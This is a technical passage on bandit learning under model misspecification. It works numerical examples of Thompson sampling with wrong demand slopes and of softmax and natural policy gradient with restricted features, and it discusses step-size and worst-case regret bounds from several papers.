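Dai and colleagues apply this to a monopolist who doesn't know how much customers will buy. True sales at price p are ω* − βp plus normal noise with variance 1. The monopolist has two demand models with different intercepts, ω_H and ω_L, and both assume a slope of β̂ instead of β. There are no costs, so the best price under a model with intercept ω is ω/(2β̂). With ω̄ as the average of the two intercepts, the drift towards the high-intercept model at price p is

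Δ(p) = (ω_H − ω_L)(ω* − ω̄ + (β̂ − β)p).

The numbers in the cases below are worked from this formula.

Suppose the intercepts are 12 and 8 and both models assume a slope of 1, while the true slope is 1.5 and the true intercept is 12.5. The models' best prices are $6 and $4. At $6, the models forecast sales of 6 and 2, and true average sales are 3.5, which is closer to the low forecast. At $4, they forecast 8 and 4, and true average sales are 6.5, which is closer to the high one. The drifts are −2 at $6 and +2 at $4, so charging the high price produces evidence for the low-intercept model, and charging the low price produces evidence for the high-intercept model. Because the drifts are the same size, Thompson sampling charges each price half the time. True average revenue is $21 at $6 and $26 at $4, so the monopolist loses an average of $2.50 a round compared with always charging $4.

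Now suppose both models overestimate how strongly customers react to price. They assume a slope of 1.5, with intercepts of 12 and 9, but the true slope is 1 and the true intercept is 8.75. The models' best prices are $4 and $3. The log-odds drift by +0.75 a round at $4 and −0.75 at $3, so sales at each price tend to favor the model that recommends it. A single round's sales move the log-odds with a standard deviation of 3, four times the drift, so chance dominates the early rounds. Starting from even odds, Thompson sampling is equally likely to settle on either price. Revenue is $19 a round at $4 and $17.25 at $3, so a monopolist who settles on $3 loses $1.75 in every later round.

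Both outcomes occur only if the true intercept falls within a fairly narrow range, from 12 to 13 in the first case and from 8.5 to 9 in the second. Outside that range, one model fits better at both prices, but the monopolist can still settle on the less profitable price. If the true intercept in the first case were 14, the monopolist would come to believe the high-intercept model and settle on $6, which earns $30 a round, although $4 would earn $32.

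A richer class of models helps here even if the slope is still wrong. Dai and colleagues note that the same slope error leads to a single stable price if the intercept can take any value and the monopolist maximizes expected revenue. With the first case's numbers, that price is $5. True sales are then 5, which matches the forecast of a model with an intercept of 10 and a slope of 1, and $5 is also the best price under that model. Revenue is $25, more than the $23.50 average from switching between $4 and $6 but less than the maximum of about $26.04, which requires a price of roughly $4.17.

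### What the failure depends on

As Dai and colleagues point out, the signs of the drifts depend only on the truth and the model class. Any rule that acts on the posterior and keeps trying both arms therefore faces the same three regimes, with or without Thompson sampling's random draws. The choice of rule affects how often the learner picks each arm along the way and how likely each endpoint is. Fitting the same likelihood by gradient steps would not change the signs either.

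This failure can happen even when the class contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose two arms have true means of 1 and 0. Model ν predicts 1 and 0.01, so its largest error is 0.01 and acting on it loses no reward. Model γ predicts −1 and 0, so it is badly wrong about the first arm but exactly right about the second, which it ranks higher. The drifts are +2 on the first arm and −0.00005 on the second. This is a self-confirming case, so with positive probability Thompson sampling settles on the second arm and loses 1 per round forever. The same would be true if ν's error were 0.001.

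That supports the part of the strong claim that says a posterior learner can have linear regret from an error of any size. The support is weaker than it looks, because the probability of linear regret is probably tiny. Evidence from the second arm builds up so slowly that the learner will almost always try the first arm again before that evidence becomes decisive, and a single reward from the first arm moves the log-odds by 2 on average. The expected loss may therefore shrink with the error. The theorem doesn't settle whether it does, because it gives no simple formula for the probability.

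With more than two models, either the posterior keeps moving among all of them or some drop out, and the same rules then apply to the models that remain. Dai and colleagues find that endless movement among all the models becomes harder to sustain as the number of models grows, so a large class should usually end up with one model or a few.

An earlier version of this work, which Xinyu Dai wrote alone in 2025, included simulations in which the learner assumed a quadratic reward curve but the true curve had a dip around its peak. Over 20,000 rounds, the most probable parameters never settled on one set of values. Average regret leveled off instead of falling to zero, though it compared fairly well with that of a correctly specified learner.

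### Separate priors and the noise level

Defenders of posterior learners can reply that a separate prior for average sales at each price would remove the pricing failure, just as nine separate averages would for the shop. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) gives the typical regret of Thompson sampling with two arms and unit-variance normal rewards as about 2 log T divided by the gap. In the pricing example, the gap is $5, and revenue at $6 has a variance of 36 because each unit of noise in sales is worth $6. Multiplying the formula by that variance gives a loss of about $200 over a million rounds, whereas the learner with the wrong slope would lose $2.5 million.

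This reply is correct as far as it goes. It means that the failure belongs to the assumed structure and not to Bayes' rule.

A learner with separate priors still makes an assumption about the noise. Fan and Glynn studied algorithms, including Thompson sampling, whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible within a given family of reward distributions. Suppose such a learner assumes normal rewards with variance σ² when the actual variance is σ₀². With two arms, the probability that it plays the worse arm more than x times shrinks roughly like x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the actual variance is larger than assumed, the expected number of plays of the worse arm over T rounds grows at least nearly as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²), instead of like log T.

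The severity depends on the size of the error. Ignoring constants, if the actual variance is four times the assumed one, regret grows as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 at a million rounds, whereas log T is about 14. If the actual variance is only 10% larger, the power of T is about 3.5 at that point and would not overtake log T within any realistic horizon. Fan and Glynn are right that a slight error eventually ruins logarithmic regret, but this can take a very long time. The exponent also rises smoothly from zero as the error grows and stays below 1, so this failure is much more gradual than the pricing one.

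The failure usually starts when the best arm happens to give poor rewards the first few times. The learner then underestimates that arm and rarely plays it again, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. Understating the noise gives those first rewards too much weight. Rewards that are correlated over time have a similar effect, because a run of poor rewards then contains less information than the learner assumes. Fan and Glynn proved this for KL-UCB, an algorithm that plays the arm with the highest plausible mean. If each arm's rewards have a correlation of 0.5 from one play to the next, the expected number of plays of the worse arm grows at least nearly as fast as T^(2/3), even when the assumed variance is correct.

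Their remedy is more exploration. They increase KL-UCB's exploration by a factor of 1 + b. When rewards are normally distributed, this keeps regret logarithmic as long as the actual variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. However, expected regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b. For a learner that loses very little, doubling the regret seems a reasonable tradeoff for protection against a variance twice as large as expected.

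A tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, has much the same effect on Thompson sampling. With normal rewards, tempering is equivalent to dividing the assumed variance by w, so w = 0.5 exactly corrects an assumed variance that is half the true one. Tempering doesn't help the monopolist with the wrong slope, because it multiplies both drifts by w without changing their signs. In the first pricing case, w = 0.5 changes the drifts from −2 and +2 to −1 and +1, and the monopolist still charges each price half the time.

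The bootstrap refits the model to resampled data and uses the spread of the fits to measure uncertainty. It relies less on the assumed noise level than a posterior learner does, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments. But if it refits the same two demand curves, it has the same slope error.

A wider posterior can be useful even when the model is correct. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, note that the only worst-case bound then known for linear models required inflating the posterior variance. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove a bound that doesn't require inflation for action sets with a smooth, strongly curved boundary.

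### Wrong priors

A prior can be wrong even when the model class contains the truth. The learner then starts with too little probability on the right model, but data can correct this. For comparison, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that when the prior is correct, meaning that the problem is drawn from it, Thompson sampling picks a suboptimal arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy.

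Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) bounded how much reward a learner loses when its prior is somewhat wrong, in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. They measure the prior's error by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and right priors give to any event. Over H rounds, with mean rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2H²ε less than with the right one.

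The bound grows with H² because errors compound. In each round, the wrong prior changes the learner's choice with probability at most about 2ε. Over H rounds, the probability that the two learners ever choose differently is then at most about 2εH, and once they do, their total rewards can differ by up to H. For a news site that makes ten recommendations to each new visitor, with ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of at most 2 clicks out of 10. With 50 recommendations, it allows a loss of all 50 clicks, so it no longer guarantees anything. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for the worst priors, the bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

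Over long horizons, it is enough for the prior to give the truth a "grain" of probability, because the learner should then eventually find the best policy. The bound is therefore most useful for short tasks.

Simchowitz and colleagues write that performance "degrades gracefully" as the prior gets worse, and their theorem proves this for a fixed number of rounds. So gradual loss is not unique to gradient methods. But the theorem doesn't cover the monopolist, because it assumes that only the prior is wrong. Both of the monopolist's models have the wrong slope, so no prior over them can include the true model.

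Not all Bayesian methods are stable in this way. A rule that always plays a certain arm if the prior gives that arm any chance of being best could change its behavior completely after a tiny change in the prior. Thompson sampling avoids this because a small change in the posterior changes the probability of each action only slightly. A variant that draws k models per round and plays the arm with the highest single draw is up to k times as sensitive.

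### Failures of a correct model

A posterior learner can also do badly with the right likelihood. Zhang and Combes (2024), in *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits*, describe a "mismatched sampling paradox" in which a deliberately wrong posterior performs better than the correct one. The learner chooses between two bundles with the same number of items. Each item gives a reward of 0 or 1, with its own fixed probability of giving 1, and the learner sees the reward from every item in the chosen bundle. The natural posterior has a separate beta distribution for each item, starting from a flat prior.

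Suppose each bundle has 400 items, and the learner begins with one that pays an average of 390 a round, while the other would pay 394. To evaluate the untried bundle, Thompson sampling draws 400 success rates from flat distributions and adds them up. High and low draws cancel out, so the total is nearly always within 20 of 200 and almost never near 390. The learner may therefore go millions of rounds without trying the better bundle. For this size and gap, a lower bound quoted by Zhang and Combes puts the regret at about 980,000 after a million rounds. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (2021) finds that in some problems of this kind Thompson sampling does worse than choosing at random over any practical horizon.

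Zhang and Combes's alternative treats the payments as normally distributed, although each is 0 or 1. It tries every item at least once and then draws each item's value from a normal distribution around its observed average, with extra variance that depends on the size of the bundles. They proved that this learner's regret grows only polynomially with the number of items, whereas the regret of a learner that uses the correct posterior can grow exponentially.

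The alternative also explores more, both at the start and through its extra variance, so the comparison does not show that wrong likelihoods are good for learners. Earlier general bounds for Thompson sampling without this extra exploration all contained an exponential term. The flat prior is also partly responsible, because it assigns an astronomically small probability to bundles in which nearly every item gives a reward, and the learner therefore has little reason to look for one. Guarantees that average over the prior give almost no weight to such a problem, however common it may be in practice.

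In high dimensions, Thompson sampling can fail even on average over a correct prior. Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, study a learner that picks points in a d-dimensional space to minimize an unknown convex (bowl-shaped) loss. In one dimension, the regret of Thompson sampling grows roughly like √n over n rounds, but they show that in many dimensions it can "fail catastrophically". Thompson sampling plays only points that are optimal under some plausible model, and those points may reveal very little about which model is true.

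Thompson sampling copes if the loss depends on the point only through a single weighted sum of its coordinates, even if the weights and the link function that turns the sum into a loss are both unknown. For convex links that never decrease, Bakhtiari and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d^2.5·√n, up to logarithmic factors. They suspected that Thompson sampling would also cope with convex links that decrease and then increase. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (Li, 2026) proves this, with a weaker bound of order d^4.5·√n. The key step bounds the number of loss functions whose minimum points give no information about one another, and here that bound is of order d². Li presents the result as qualitative. Its constants are so large that, even in one dimension, the regret bound is worse than the trivial one, a loss of 1 every round, until several quadrillion rounds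 have passed.

In these theorems the link is unknown, but the prior ranges over many possible links that include the true one, so the problem is realizable. A learner that commits to a single wrong link has no such guarantee.

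## Proofs about policy gradient learners with restricted features

A short calculation explains why a policy gradient learner needs no reward model to estimate the gradient of its true expected reward.

### The score-function identity

Write π(a) for the probability that the learner chooses arm a, r(a) for that arm's mean reward, and θ for the parameters that set the probabilities. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a)r(a). Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the mean rewards, so

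∇J = Σ r(a)∇π(a) = Σ π(a)r(a)∇log π(a).

The second step holds because ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a). The last sum is an average over arms drawn with the learner's own probabilities. If A is the arm that the learner draws and R is the reward it receives, then

∇J = E[R ∇log π(A)].

This is the score-function identity. The learner can compute ∇log π(A) because it knows its own policy, and it observes R. Their product is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The derivation assumes that each arm has a mean reward, but nothing about the shape of the reward distribution or how the arms are related. If the means drift, the estimate is still unbiased for the current round's gradient.

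For a softmax policy with one score per arm, the identity gives the update rule used in the earlier sections. On average, the score of arm b changes by the step size times π(b)(r(b) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's expected reward. Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the learner chooses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Then r̄ is 0.58, and the true gradient for the first arm's score is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.58) = 0.064. The learner follows this gradient on average without computing it. With a step size of 1, drawing the first arm raises that arm's score by an average of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and drawing the second lowers the first arm's score by an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Weighted by the probability of each draw, these changes average 0.2 × 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064.

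An unbiased gradient estimate does not guarantee that the learner finds the best arm, because the gradient is zero for any policy that always picks the same arm, even the worst one. The estimates are also noisy, but the noise is limited. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average squared length of the estimate is at most 2 and shrinks as the policy approaches always picking one arm.

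A more basic problem is that the policy class may be too small to include a policy that concentrates on the best action. The shop whose best price is $5 might use a softmax policy in which each price's score is θ times the price. The most likely price is then always $1 or $9, unless θ is zero and all nine prices are equally likely. The best policy in this class has θ = 0 and earns an average of $18.33 a day. Small steps along the exact gradient lead there from any starting point, and the shop then keeps earning $6.67 a day less than it would by charging $5. When the shop used the same straight line to predict revenue, it lost $16 a day. Following the gradient of true revenue therefore cuts the daily loss by more than half, but regret still grows linearly. Adding the square of the price as a second feature would let the policy concentrate on $5.

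### Three problems with nearly the same fitting error

The shop's policy class excludes the best action. Mei and colleagues' work on ordering conditions studies cases where the class can get arbitrarily close to always choosing the best action, but the learner may still not find it. Each action's score is the sum of its features weighted by the parameters θ. With fewer features than actions, every update changes the scores of several actions at once.

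Each of their three main examples has four actions, with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two features per action. All three use the same four feature vectors and differ only in which action has which vector. Treated as map coordinates, the vectors point east (2, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −2). When the parameters are far from zero in one of these directions, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the action whose vector points that way.

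The fitting error in the table is the smallest Euclidean distance between the true rewards and any linear prediction from the features. All three fitting errors are far larger than 3, the difference between the best and worst rewards.

| | Reward of the action to the east, north, west, south | Fitting error | Fitted rewards for the actions worth 9, 8, 7, 6 | Softmax policy gradient ends at | Natural policy gradient ends at |
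|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 14.2 | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Example 2 | 6, 8, 7, 9 | 14.3 | 4, −2, −1, 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Example 3 | 6, 7, 9, 8 | 14.6 | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | 9 | 8 |

Softmax policy gradient, the standard method, climbs the surface of expected reward. Far from the center, this surface consists of four plateaus, and the learner can move from one plateau to a neighboring one if it is higher. In Example 1, the plateaus rise from 6 in the east through 7 and 8 to 9 in the south, so an uphill path leads to the highest plateau from anywhere. In Example 2, the northern plateau has a height of 8 and lies between plateaus of 6 and 7, so a learner that reaches it has no uphill path to the 9 in the south. In Example 3, every plateau except the best has a higher neighbor.

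Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that learning does not slow down when some probabilities are small. In the version that Mei and colleagues analyze, each step fits the rewards by least squares as a linear function of the features and adds a multiple of the fitted rewards to the scores. The fit does not depend on the current policy, so the parameters move in the same direction at every step. That direction is (0.8, −2.2) in Example 1, (1, −2) in Example 2 and (0.6, −1.8) in Example 3. All three point mainly south, so the learner ends up choosing whichever action lies there.

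This version of natural policy gradient relies on a fitted reward model, so it fails in Example 3 in the same way as a learner that fits a linear model to equal amounts of data from each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Researchers call both this method and softmax policy gradient "policy gradients", but only the softmax version avoids fitting rewards.

Mei and colleagues conclude that fitting error does not determine whether either method succeeds. Rescaling the examples can make their errors identical without changing the outcomes.

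### When the right order is enough

Mei and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient converges to the best action from any starting point if and only if the fitted rewards rank that action strictly first. When it converges, the remaining loss shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If the best action ties with another in the fitted rewards, the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

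The theorem for softmax policy gradient instead depends on whether some linear function of the features ranks all the actions in the same order as their rewards. The function's values can be far from the rewards. In Example 1, the weights (−1, −1) give the actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6 the values 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are in the right order. In Example 3, the weights (−3, −1) give 3, 2, −1 and −6. In Example 2, no weights work. Ranking 9 above 8 requires a negative second weight, and ranking 7 above 6 requires a negative first weight, but two negative weights rank 7 above 8 because they give the action with reward 7 a positive value and the action with reward 8 a negative one.

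To see why the order matters, write x(i) for the feature vector of action i. The gradient is a sum over pairs of actions in which i has a higher reward than j:

∇J = Σ π(i)π(j)(r(i) − r(j))(x(i) − x(j)).

Each pair pushes the parameters towards the features of the better action and away from those of the worse one. Suppose the weights w rank the actions correctly. For a pair in which i is better than j, the push along w is π(i)π(j)(r(i) − r(j)) times the difference between the values w assigns to i and j. Both differences are positive, so every pair pushes the parameters forward along w. The sum of these pushes is the covariance, under the current policy, between the true rewards and the values assigned by w. In Example 1, with all four actions equally likely, it is 1.75.

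This covariance is always positive, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite parameter values. The parameters therefore keep growing, and the policy's probability of choosing a single action approaches one. To prove that this action is the best one, Mei and colleagues added a "non-domination" condition, which requires each action's feature vector to have a larger inner product with itself than with any other action's vector.

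A condition like this is necessary, because softmax policy gradient can fail even when the rewards are exactly linear in the features. Mei and colleagues prove this with three actions whose features are (0, −2), (−10, 4) and (0, 1). The weights (−1, −2) give their rewards of 4, 2 and −2. The learner starts with nearly all its probability on the second action, and the worst action is eight times as likely as the best. Most of the available improvement comes from avoiding the worst action. The step that does this raises the second parameter, which lowers the best action's score. The best action therefore keeps becoming less likely relative to the worst, and the learner's expected reward stays more than 2 below the best action's reward forever.

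This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim about gradual loss. The learner follows the gradient of true expected reward and its features describe the rewards perfectly, but its regret is still linear. Mei and colleagues quote an earlier bound that limits the loss of natural policy gradient to a term that vanishes over time plus a multiple of the fitting error. This is a form of graceful degradation, but the bound applies to the method that fits a reward model.

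### A correction to the theorem

The theorem for softmax policy gradient is wrong as stated. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei et al., 2025) reports a counterexample that the original team found. It has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and features (0, −1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). The weights (−2, −1) rank the arms correctly, and the non-domination condition holds, but the learner still fails if it starts with the middle arm far ahead and the best arm far behind the worst. If the middle arm's first feature is changed from 0.6 to −0.3, the learner succeeds from every starting point.

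Lin and colleagues replace non-domination with a condition on how comparisons between pairs of arms affect the best arm's lead. When i is better than j, their comparison pushes the parameters along x(i) − x(j). This changes the best arm's lead over another arm k in proportion to the inner product of x(i) − x(j) with x(best) − x(k). The new condition requires that this product is never negative when i is better than both j and k, so evidence that i beats j cannot reduce the best arm's lead over an arm worse than i. The product must also be strictly positive in certain cases. The counterexample violates this condition because evidence that the middle arm beats the worst one reduces the best arm's lead over the worst, with an inner product of −0.2.

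A learner with a separate score for each arm always satisfies this condition. Example 1 satisfies it too, so the learner is still proven to succeed there from every starting point. Example 3 does not, because evidence that the action worth 9 beats the one worth 8 pushes the parameters along (−1, 2), which reduces the lead of the best action over the one worth 7. The corrected theorem therefore does not cover Example 3. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so the learner may still succeed there from every starting point, and the arrangement of the plateaus suggests that it does.

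Lin and colleagues also prove that softmax policy gradient can fail in Example 2. If the second parameter starts above 1, the action worth 8 is at least 20 times as likely as the one worth 9. The parameter can then only rise, so the best action never becomes as likely as the action worth 8. If all actions start equally likely, however, the first exact gradient step lowers both parameters and makes the best action the most likely one.

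Nobody can check these conditions in advance, because that requires knowing the true order of the rewards. A designer can only choose features that seem likely to satisfy them, such as features that make good actions resemble one another.

All the results in Mei and colleagues' examples also use exact gradients. The algorithm knows every action's true mean reward and averages over the whole policy at each step. A learner with that information would already know the best action, so these proofs describe the shape of the optimization problem, not how a bandit learner learns from limited feedback. Lin and colleagues extend their own theorem to sampled rewards. If the new feature condition holds and no two arms have the same mean reward, the learner converges to the best arm with probability 1. With any constant step size, its average loss eventually shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T. They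 also prove a rate of 1/T for small enough step sizes, but the constant depends on how low the best arm's probability ever falls.

### What softmax policy gradient costs in speed

In Example 1, both methods reach the best action, but Mei and colleagues ran natural policy gradient for 85 steps and softmax policy gradient for 8.5 million. Both runs used a step size of 0.2 and the same starting point, where the best action had a probability of less than one in a trillion. Softmax policy gradient multiplies each action's contribution by its probability, so an action this unlikely barely affects the updates. A learner with exact gradients can still compute that tiny effect, but one using sampled rewards would have no direct evidence about the best action until updates from other actions had made it much more likely.

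Natural policy gradient loses its advantage when it has to rely on samples. With one score per arm, it adds the step size times R/π(A) to the score of the chosen arm and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose two arms always pay 2 and 1, the step size is 1 and both arms start equally likely. If the learner chooses the worse arm first, that arm's score rises by 2 and its probability rises to 0.88. Choosing it twice more raises the probability to 0.96 and then 0.98. The chance of trying the better arm shrinks so fast that, before its first choice, the learner has a 41% chance of never trying it.

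The softmax learner avoids this trap because its updates contain the factor (1 − probability). *Small steps no more* shows that even if the learner keeps drawing the same arm, the chance of drawing a different one shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. These chances add up to infinity, so the learner will eventually draw another arm. The paper uses this to prove that a softmax learner with one score per arm converges to the best arm with probability 1 for any constant step size, if rewards are bounded and no two arms have the same mean.

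That guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Suppose the worse arm always gives a reward of 1 and the step size is 5. If the learner chooses the worse arm first, the probability of choosing it again rises to 0.993. After n more rounds, the chance of trying the better arm is about 1/(149 + 10n). Multiplying the chances of missing the better arm in each round, including the first, gives a probability of about one in six that the learner never tries it in a million rounds.

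### How small the steps have to be

Smaller steps prevent early luck from deciding the outcome, but they slow learning. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved convergence for a step size of Δ²/(40K^1.5 R³), where K is the number of arms, R is the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards. With ten arms, Δ = 0.1 and R = 1, the step size is about 0.000008. If the mean rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, a learner that starts with equal probabilities would need about 2.8 million rounds at its initial rate of learning to raise the best arm's score by 1.

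The proof also shows why the step size does not have to shrink over time. Ordinary stochastic gradient methods need shrinking steps because the noise remains after progress has slowed. In a softmax bandit, the noise and the progress shrink together as the policy approaches certainty. The expected loss in round t is then at most C/t, but C is at least 25 million in the ten-arm case, so the bound is not useful until tens of millions of rounds have passed.

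Mei, Zhong and colleagues used a much larger step size of 0.01 in their simulations, which had ten arms and noisy rewards. When all arms started with equal probability, the loss did fall roughly in proportion to 1/t over two million rounds. When the best arm started with a probability of 0.03 or 0.02, the learner stayed on a plateau for a long time before improving. Subtracting the average past reward as a baseline, which textbooks recommend for reducing noise, made these runs worse. The average was close to the reward of the arm the learner already favored, so the best arm's score rose very little when the learner tried it.

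Other researchers have examined how much regret builds up along the way. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved that over n rounds with k arms, regret is at most of order k·log(k)·log(n)/η if the step size η is no larger than

Δmin²/(120·Δmax·log(nk)).

Here Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and a worse one, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the same ten arms and a million rounds, the largest allowed step size is about 0.000006, and the regret bound, ignoring its unstated constant, is about 55 million. A learner that chose the worst arm in every round would have a regret of only 900,000, so the bound is informative only over many more rounds.

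The dependence on the square of the smallest gap is a problem because two nearly equal arms at the top force the learner to take tiny steps. Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing". However, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), his earlier analysis of the same algorithm in continuous time, suggests that it is unavoidable. In that paper, Lattimore considered a problem with one arm worth 1, another worth 1 − Δmin and the rest worth 0. If the step size is a large enough multiple of Δmin², regret grows in proportion to nΔmin even when n is large.

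A formula from Lattimore's proof helps to explain this. Let b be the best arm, a a slightly worse one, Δ the gap between them, and G the policy's current expected loss per round. The log-odds of b over a change on average by

η[(π(b) − π(a))G + π(a)Δ].

The second term is the best arm's true advantage. The first term favors whichever of the two arms is already more likely, and it is large while the policy still often picks bad arms. Suppose G is 0.5, Δ is 0.1, and the probabilities have drifted by chance to 0.08 for the best arm and 0.12 for its rival. The bracketed expression is then −0.02 + 0.012 = −0.008, so the best arm falls further behind on average, even though the gradient estimate is unbiased. At this stage the learner gains more reward by moving away from the bad arms, and the rival benefits more from that move because it is already more likely. Small steps prevent such a lead from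 arising by chance early on.

The exact limit on the step size depends on the problem and on how long the learner runs. Lattimore reports several results by Baudry, Johnson and colleagues from *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* (2025). They found a flaw in the regret argument of Mei, Zhong and colleagues, and Lattimore thinks a corrected version would probably give regret that grows like a power of log n. They also proved that when all the worse arms have the same gap, a step size proportional to that gap divided by k is small enough for logarithmic regret. But if the step size exceeds 3·log(3)/(k − 1), some problem with a gap of at least one half has regret that grows at least as fast as n^(2/3). For ten arms, the threshold is about 0.37.

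*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes Lattimore's conditions on the step size and finds that the threshold for logarithmic regret scales as one over the number of arms, as Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. This result and Lattimore's lower bound probably concern different stages of learning, which would explain why they seem to conflict. The regret of a learner that eventually converges can still grow linearly for a very long time before the growth becomes logarithmic.

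### The two-price problem again

In the pricing problem based on Dai and colleagues, Thompson sampling with the wrong demand slope kept switching between $6 and $4. For a softmax learner with one score for each price, the log-odds of the better price rise on average by 2ηπ(1 − π)Δ per round, where η is the step size, π is the probability of choosing that price, and Δ is the difference in expected reward between the two prices. This increase is positive whatever the slope of the true demand curve.

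The theorems apply if we divide revenue by 50 and cut off extreme noise values so that rewards stay between 0 and 1. The $5 gap then becomes 0.1. With even starting odds and a step size of 0.1, the probability of charging $4 would reach 95% after about 1,200 rounds if every update equaled its expected value. The total loss over a million rounds would be about $2,700, or somewhat more with random variation, compared with $2.5 million for Thompson sampling with the wrong slope.

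This comparison depends heavily on the step size. Over a million rounds, Lattimore's theorem guarantees logarithmic regret for two arms only if the step size is at most about 0.00006. By the same calculation, a learner with that step size would choose the better price with a probability of only 88% at the end of the million rounds, and would lose about $1.26 million in total, about half as much as the misspecified Thompson sampler. A step size of 0.1 is far better here, but the monopolist would have to choose it without knowing the gap.

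In the other pricing case, where Thompson sampling was equally likely to settle on $4 or on the less profitable $3, the softmax learner eventually settles on $4 with probability 1. Large steps can still delay this for a long time. If the monopolist kept the step size at 0.1 but measured revenue in dollars, each update would be 50 times as large. A calculation that ignores the noise in sales then gives the learner about a 1% chance of never trying $4 in a million rounds.

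The softmax learner does better in these cases mainly because it gives each price its own score. If Thompson sampling had a separate prior for each price and a reasonable estimate of the noise, it would lose less than a tenth as much in the first case as the softmax learner does with a well-chosen step size, and it would not need the gap as an input.

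## Worst-case bounds for all learners

Keeping a separate score or prior for each action is practical with two prices but not with a million products. With that many, a learner has to rely on shared features, which usually describe the rewards imperfectly. Some of the resulting loss is unavoidable, whether the learner follows gradients, fits a model or updates a posterior.

### How fitting enlarges a small error

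Suppose there are k actions with d features each, and some linear function of the features predicts every mean reward to within ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, gave an algorithm whose regret over n rounds is at most of order

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

The term √(dn log(nk)) is the regret from learning with noisy rewards, and its average per round goes to zero as n grows. The regret from misspecification, given by the term with ε, keeps accumulating for as long as the learner runs. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ε√d is 0.1, so the learner loses about 0.1 per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that already had the best linear model would lose at most 2ε = 0.02 per round.

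The loss is larger because the learner has to fit the model, and small errors can add up in the fit. Suppose 100 actions each have their own feature, and the model predicts the reward of another action as a tenth of the sum of their rewards. If all 100 rewards are 0.01 higher than in the best linear model, a fit to those actions will overshoot that model's prediction for the other action by 100 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.1.

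The general argument runs as follows. Let a stand for both an action and its feature vector, and write its mean reward as ⟨a, θ⟩ + Δ(a), where Δ(a) is the model's error and is never larger than ε in size. Suppose the learner takes action a in a fraction w(a) of its trials, and let G = Σ w(a)aaᵀ. Ignoring noise, the least-squares estimate θ̂ satisfies, for any action b,

⟨b, θ̂ − θ⟩ = Σ w(a)Δ(a)⟨b, G⁻¹a⟩ ≤ ε Σ w(a)|⟨b, G⁻¹a⟩| ≤ ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b).

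The last step holds because the average of absolute values is at most the square root of the average of their squares. The term bᵀG⁻¹b measures how far the learner has to extrapolate from its data to predict b. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of the fractions w(a) makes this term at most d for every action, so the error is at most ε√d.

The shop with two displays extrapolated much further than this. Its features were 1 for the small display and 10 for the large one, and its best model was wrong by $2. With data from the small display only, bᵀG⁻¹b is 100 for the large display, so an error of $2 can grow tenfold. The shop's error did grow to $20, because it predicted a loss of $10 where the best model predicted a profit of $10. If the shop had started with the large display, bᵀG⁻¹b would have been at most 1, and the error would not have grown.

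Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm, phased elimination, spreads its trials according to such fractions. After each phase it fits the model, drops every action whose predicted reward is well below the highest, and doubles the length of the next phase. With 100 features, it needs to try only about 630 different actions per phase, even if there are a million. It can run without being given ε, but the bound then includes an extra factor of log n, which is about 14 at a million rounds and makes the bound useless in this example. A learner given ε can use it to set its thresholds and avoid this factor.

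### What no learner can avoid

For some sets of features, Lattimore and colleagues proved that every algorithm has, on at least one problem, a regret of at least

ε · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 log k)).

A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the proof assigns one to each action. A single secret action has a positive reward, and all the others have zero reward. A linear model that points towards the secret action predicts its reward exactly and predicts almost zero for the rest, so its largest error is only ε. But each failed trial rules out only the action tried, so the learner has to search through about half of the actions.

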